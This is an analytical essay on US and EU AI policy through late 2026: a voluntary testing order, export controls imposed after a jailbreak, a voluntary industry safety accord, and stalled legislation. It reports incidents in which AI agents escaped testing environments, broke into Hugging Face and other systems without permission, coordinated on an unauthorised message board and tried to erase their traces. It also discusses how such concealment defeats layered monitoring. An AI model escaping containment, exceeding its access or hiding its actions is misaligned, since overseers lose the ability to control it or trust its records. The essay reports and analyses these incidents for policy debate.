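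All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order had compelled companies to report their test results. Trump's order would give officials more, because they would handle the model itself, but only if the company agreed. It was also narrower, because it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

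### Eighteen days under export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then told the administration it had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. On 12 June Lutnick called Amodei, at Trump's direction, and said a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Ball says Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice.

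The letter barred foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. When Amodei called Lutnick back to say that the letter would have this effect, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

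Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that they had fixed the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA tested the changes and asked for more. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models were available again the next day.

A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests before acting, and the agencies' rejection of the first fixes suggests they were examining a real problem. But cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, officials had little reason to single out Anthropic. Ball, who was about to join Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, saw a mixture of genuine concern, inexperience with advanced models and politics. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that the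 official explanation kept changing and ended up being about access for a South Korean telecommunications company.

Without waiting for a letter of its own, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration approved a general release in early July, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

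### What moved officials

Several things changed in the spring of 2026, and the dates help to tell them apart.

Voters were already angry about AI, blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and fearing for their jobs. Chris McGuire, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that refusing all regulation would soon be "politically untenable". Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for compulsory testing of advanced models. But the White House had published its hands-off framework in March despite the same anger. The June order does not mention electricity bills or jobs, and it became milder between May and June, the opposite of what Bannon's group wanted. Public anger probably made the change easier for Trump without causing it.

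The danger to banks and other infrastructure has much better support. Bessent raised it on the first day. The order put his department in charge of the clearinghouse and named community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities among those that needed help. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it strange that the Treasury would run a cybersecurity programme and suspected that Bessent's influence was the reason. As treasury secretary, Bessent did not need to be convinced that a banking crisis would be bad or that preventing one was his job.

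Bessent was also a better messenger than Anthropic, which was in court against the government and which officials had spent a year accusing of scaremongering. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* quotes a source saying that banks and infrastructure companies trusted Bessent as a "sober actor", and reports that Wiles was receptive to his worries about the financial sector. When Amazon found the jailbreak, its chief executive told Bessent, even though Bessent did not oversee AI testing.

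These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, at a time when Bessent was quarrelling with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who should lead. Allies of either man had reasons to exaggerate. Bessent's influence also had limits, since he could not prevent one phone call from derailing the May ceremony. It is also hard to tell how much the argument persuaded people and how much Bessent himself did, because his authority on this danger came largely from its threat to banks.

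Evidence that agencies could check seems to have done more to keep officials' attention than to get it. Bessent and Powell met the bankers before any outside body had published a test of Mythos, so unless officials had seen results in private, they first acted on Anthropic's word. Later in April, the main civilian cyber agency still had no access to the model. By early May, the NSA was using Mythos to search Microsoft products for flaws. A specialist can safely check whether an exploit works by running it on a test machine, but nobody could have safely done the same with Casagrande's test tubes.

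The government also wanted to use the model itself, which explains its sudden friendliness on 17 April better than concern about safety does. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes one group of officials removing the company's products from government while another tried to get agencies more access to them. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to about 120 companies, partly for security and partly because it feared that too little computing power would remain for government users, which Anthropic denied. The June order also helps the government get access, since it lets the NSA study a powerful hacking tool before almost anyone else. But access probably wasn't the government's only motive, since it also forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

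The danger to banks, described by someone Wiles trusted, therefore best explains the government's first moves. The agencies' own use of Mythos then made the danger hard to dismiss and gave them an interest in early access. These reasons all concerned a threat to American institutions that officials already had a duty to protect, so officials could act on them without accepting the wider case for AI safety.

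### Licensing without a law

Critics from both parties' policy circles say that the government now licenses AI models without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a fellow, argued that the voluntary order had become compulsory in practice. It also said that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

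Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, sets out the legal objection. Congress has never passed a law that lets a president approve AI models, yet companies now wait for the administration's consent. A company that has watched Anthropic lose its newest products overnight will find it hard to refuse a request from officials. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and distrusts Trump, but his worry applies to any president. Under secret rules, officials could delay a political opponent's model or give early access only to friends. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

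The export controls had some legal basis, because Congress has given the Commerce Department power over exports. It is doubtful whether that power covers keeping a model from Americans. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a statute behind it. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason not to.

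The secrecy is easier to defend for the hacking benchmark than for the rules on how a company applies, how long officials may take and how the company can appeal. Publishing the benchmark could help attackers, or let developers train a model to score just below the threshold, while the rules would reveal much less. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework of rules. Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August and then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports a White House official saying that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

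Former officials objected to this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that McGuire attacked the idea of "secret, voluntary rules". PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised Biden's administration on technology, calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed this on the earlier dismissal of AI risks, which had left the government without the experts or preparation it needed. His explanation fits what happened in biosecurity, where most of the White House's specialists had left before the administration decided it needed them.

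Before Trump signed the order, Ball had supported a short period of government access and called the informal alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". He became more alarmed once he saw that intelligence agencies would do most of the testing. He fears that they will examine models the public has never heard of against standards nobody is allowed to discuss, and that a few officials will control the most capable AI. He says he would worry about this under any president. His new employer has an interest in limiting the government's power over releases, but he had made similar arguments before he joined it.

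On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which laws it was relying on and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also argued for putting a review process into law, citing competition with China, which was the administration's favourite argument and the one Sacks had used against such a process. They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice might turn to Chinese ones, and said that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June controls.

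### What the change left out

By August, Congress had passed no law on any of this, though members had introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A president could therefore cancel the new policy without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's order.

It also did little to address loss of control. Biden's order had listed evading human control as a danger of advanced models, and members of the House had voiced concern about it in April. The June order measures only hacking ability. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own. The reviews might not have caught these incidents, because they begin when a developer is preparing to release a model, and OpenAI's models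 were still in testing. Ball expects companies to make more and more of their most important decisions at that earlier stage.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

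## The warnings of September 2026 and the voluntary accord

In July 2026, AI agents left a test without permission and broke into another company, Hugging Face, a small example of what safety researchers had long warned about. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down. Officials now had real failures to point to and warnings from people who had seen the systems at first hand, but they chose a response with no legal force. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord in which the companies promised to check themselves.

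### What the companies disclosed

*The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) describes a series of incidents at OpenAI from May to July, which ended with hundreds of agents working together to get out of their testing environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and tried to erase the traces. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, and he naturally picks the most alarming details. But he draws on two reports, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risk.

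*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident, and that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Including OpenAI, three companies were affected, so officials could not easily blame one careless laboratory.

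On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the story broke during Sam Altman's speech at OpenAI's product launch.

### Insiders who wanted to slow down

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger's reply deserves particular weight because it embarrassed his employer.

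Days later, Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not ask anyone to stop, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent evaluations, common standards and global coordination, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei and Altman agreed to give outside evaluators continuing access to their companies.

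On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company emailed congressional offices the same day, asking Congress to pass a law.

In 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that did not oblige them to do anything. Their requests in 2026 were more specific and could cost them money. Both men also needed the government's help, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Six days after OpenAI's emails, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington".

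### Two pages and four layers

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for all AI, so the title does not refer to systems far more capable than people.) Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, did not sign, and neither did Amazon. The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, and sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

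1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
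4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike the June order, the first layer covers training, which is when the agents had escaped. It also covers models that break into systems without being told to, so the administration was now asking companies to guard against the loss of control it had mocked others for fearing.

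Several layers are much better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls, the internal team and the auditor would each miss 30% of serious problems. If they miss them independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or about 3%. But if the team and the auditor see only what the controls have recorded, anything the controls miss gets past everyone, and the share is 30%. OpenAI's agents had tried to erase their traces, so this is a realistic worry. The fourth layer detects nothing itself. It is meant to stop executives from ignoring a warning, which is what OpenAI's had reportedly done.

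The accord met some of the September requests and left out others:

| Request | Who made it | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Slower improvement of models | Amodei, with Altman's agreement | Nothing |
| Independent evaluation | Amodei, Carson | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Common safety standards | Amodei, OpenAI | A promise to meet regularly and develop them |
| International coordination | Amodei, OpenAI | Nothing |
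| Binding federal rules | OpenAI, Carson | A remark that laws may eventually make sense |
| Compulsory incident reports | Carson | Nothing |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning a company could break it without a legal penalty. It also had no timetable at first. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and its members met the companies on 3 December to agree on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

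These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they are much less useful for judging quality. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees may also meet before the standards take effect, in which case they could review little except paperwork.

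### The case for self-regulation

Trump said that he would not "stifle" a technology he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and that AI companies should police themselves. He saw "a lot of commonality" among executives who had been arguing about safety. David Sacks, who was again advising him on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

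There are respectable reasons to start with a voluntary accord. The companies understand their systems better than any agency does, and there is no agreed method for auditing the controls on an AI agent, so a law passed in September might have required the wrong tests. The accord was also quick, coming less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. But the companies had already made a voluntary promise of outside scrutiny three years earlier, when they told President Biden in July 2023 that outsiders could test their models before release. Biden followed that promise with a reporting requirement three months later. Trump has said only that he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety.

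Trump also rejected calls to work with China on safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration's earlier arguments may explain why. A December 2025 order linked leadership in AI to American dominance, and Sacks had objected in May that compulsory licensing could help China catch up. If AI is a race for dominance, slowing down gives up the lead, and a safety agreement depends on the rival keeping its word.

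Amodei accepts part of this. His essay warns that declining to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", so he wants other countries to slow down too. Trump's refusals to slow down at home and to seek an agreement with China make each other easier to defend, because a slowdown at home looks reckless without an agreement. He could still be right if no agreement would hold. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had no means of verification, and a promise to train weaker models would be harder to check and more tempting to break.

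Trump faced competing political pressures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Republicans faced midterm elections in November, so Trump had a reason to be seen doing something. But he also had supporters in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI was publicly asking Congress for mandatory rules at the time, so this does not show that the donation bought a weak accord.

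### What Carson wanted instead

Carson published his argument on 17 September, twelve days before the accord, but it is still the clearest statement of what the accord lacks. He begins by observing that the most dangerous models are those that companies are still training and testing. The public never sees these models, so it depends entirely on what the companies choose to reveal.

He therefore wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents, including those that happen during internal tests, and to preserve the records. Airlines and banks already have such duties. He wants independent auditors to have guaranteed access and to work alongside government examiners. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI set the timetable and the limits. He also wants binding standards for high-risk internal tests, and more openness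 about how companies use AI in their own research, because he thinks reliance on AI may have made OpenAI's supervision lax.

The reporting duty is his strongest proposal. It is less burdensome than a ban, and it would produce the evidence that sceptics ask for, much as Casper and colleagues argued in the dispute over California's bills. Nobody has to accept a forecast to support it, because the incidents have already happened. His call for binding standards is weaker, since he does not specify what a company would have to prove before running a risky test. Government examiners would need technical skills that are scarce in Washington, although banking supervisors had to build their expertise too.

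Carson presents the agreement between researchers and chief executives as a reason for Congress to act. That agreement makes the danger harder to dismiss, but a legislator could accept that the danger is real and still not know which bill to vote for.

### Letters, briefings and unfinished bills

In 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether Congress would "actually do anything" about AI. In September 2026 he wrote to Altman about a Senate subcommittee's planned investigation, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes this inquiry and several other plans Congress was considering that month.

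Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He also arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties. The expected speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. ControlAI had relied on private briefings in Britain too, but Cotra could describe an event she had examined herself.

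The most promising bill came from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the elections. They thought the senators might introduce it within a week. If they are right about the motive, one resignation did more to start negotiations than months of reports about hacking models.

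No AI safety bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December. The plans had little in common, as Sanders wanted to stop the most advanced work while Klobuchar spoke of "commonsense guardrails". The elections, less than two months away, also made passage harder. House Democrats planned to set up a select committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, if they won the chamber. But they expected resistance from colleagues whose committees already handle AI, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. California, which had fewer such obstacles, enacted laws on independent safety assessments and a register of AI auditors.

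### Well informed and easy to distrust

By late October many people in Washington were tired of hearing from AI executives. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi (*Washington's message to AI execs*, 2026) that the industry's leaders had become a political liability and should build their products safely and say less. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the executives were failing to sell AI's value to the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe.

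These critics disliked the messengers for different reasons. Curtis wanted better salesmanship, while Khanna's complaint was an argument for regulation. Officials can be tired of Amodei and still believe that AI agents are dangerous, so the article is poor evidence that Washington had rejected the warnings themselves.

A company that warns about its own product usually knows more about it than anyone else. It has the records and the unreleased models, and no outsider could have found the agents' message board without OpenAI's help. But the company may also profit from the warning. A frightening model sounds powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and safety rules can burden smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

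An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would warn her 90% of the time if it were, but also 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. After hearing the warning, she should put the danger at

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

If an independent tester with the same skill gave false warnings only 10% of the time, her estimate would rise to about 69%. The company may know as much as the tester, but its warning is weaker evidence because she would often have heard it even if it were false.

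A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up by making it. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That warning is harder to interpret because disclosing a risk to investors also protects a company from their lawsuits.

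Anthropic weakened its position that autumn. Amodei attended the White House gathering on 29 September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. The company says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. Checking the facts first is sensible, but a company that wants to be trusted to give early warnings loses trust when it reports late. The reporting duty that Carson proposed could have prevented the dispute if it had included a deadline.

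Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths and would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. California's SB 53 uses a similar threshold, but the proposal caused a backlash, and one of the company's senior policy staff retreated from parts of it. Anthropic maintains that it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them, but officials who already suspected a hidden motive could now cite the proposal.

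An analyst quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said that the companies were raising alarms "for good reasons" but also had an incentive to advertise what their models could do, so the government needed the capacity to evaluate the models itself. The accord does little to build this capacity, because the companies hire the auditors.

### Formal steps in Brussels

The same incidents led to a more formal response in the European Union. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the European Commission's AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first such requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the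 models. One question was whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

By December, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

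European officials had a law to use, whether or not they were more alarmed than American officials. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce it, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a hypothetical company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, while breaking the White House accord carries no fine. Legislators passed the Act before the Hugging Face attack, and their successors did not need a new vote to respond to the attack.

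It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research excludes such tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could argue the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the European law has much the same gap as the American order of June, because the agents escaped before they went on the market.
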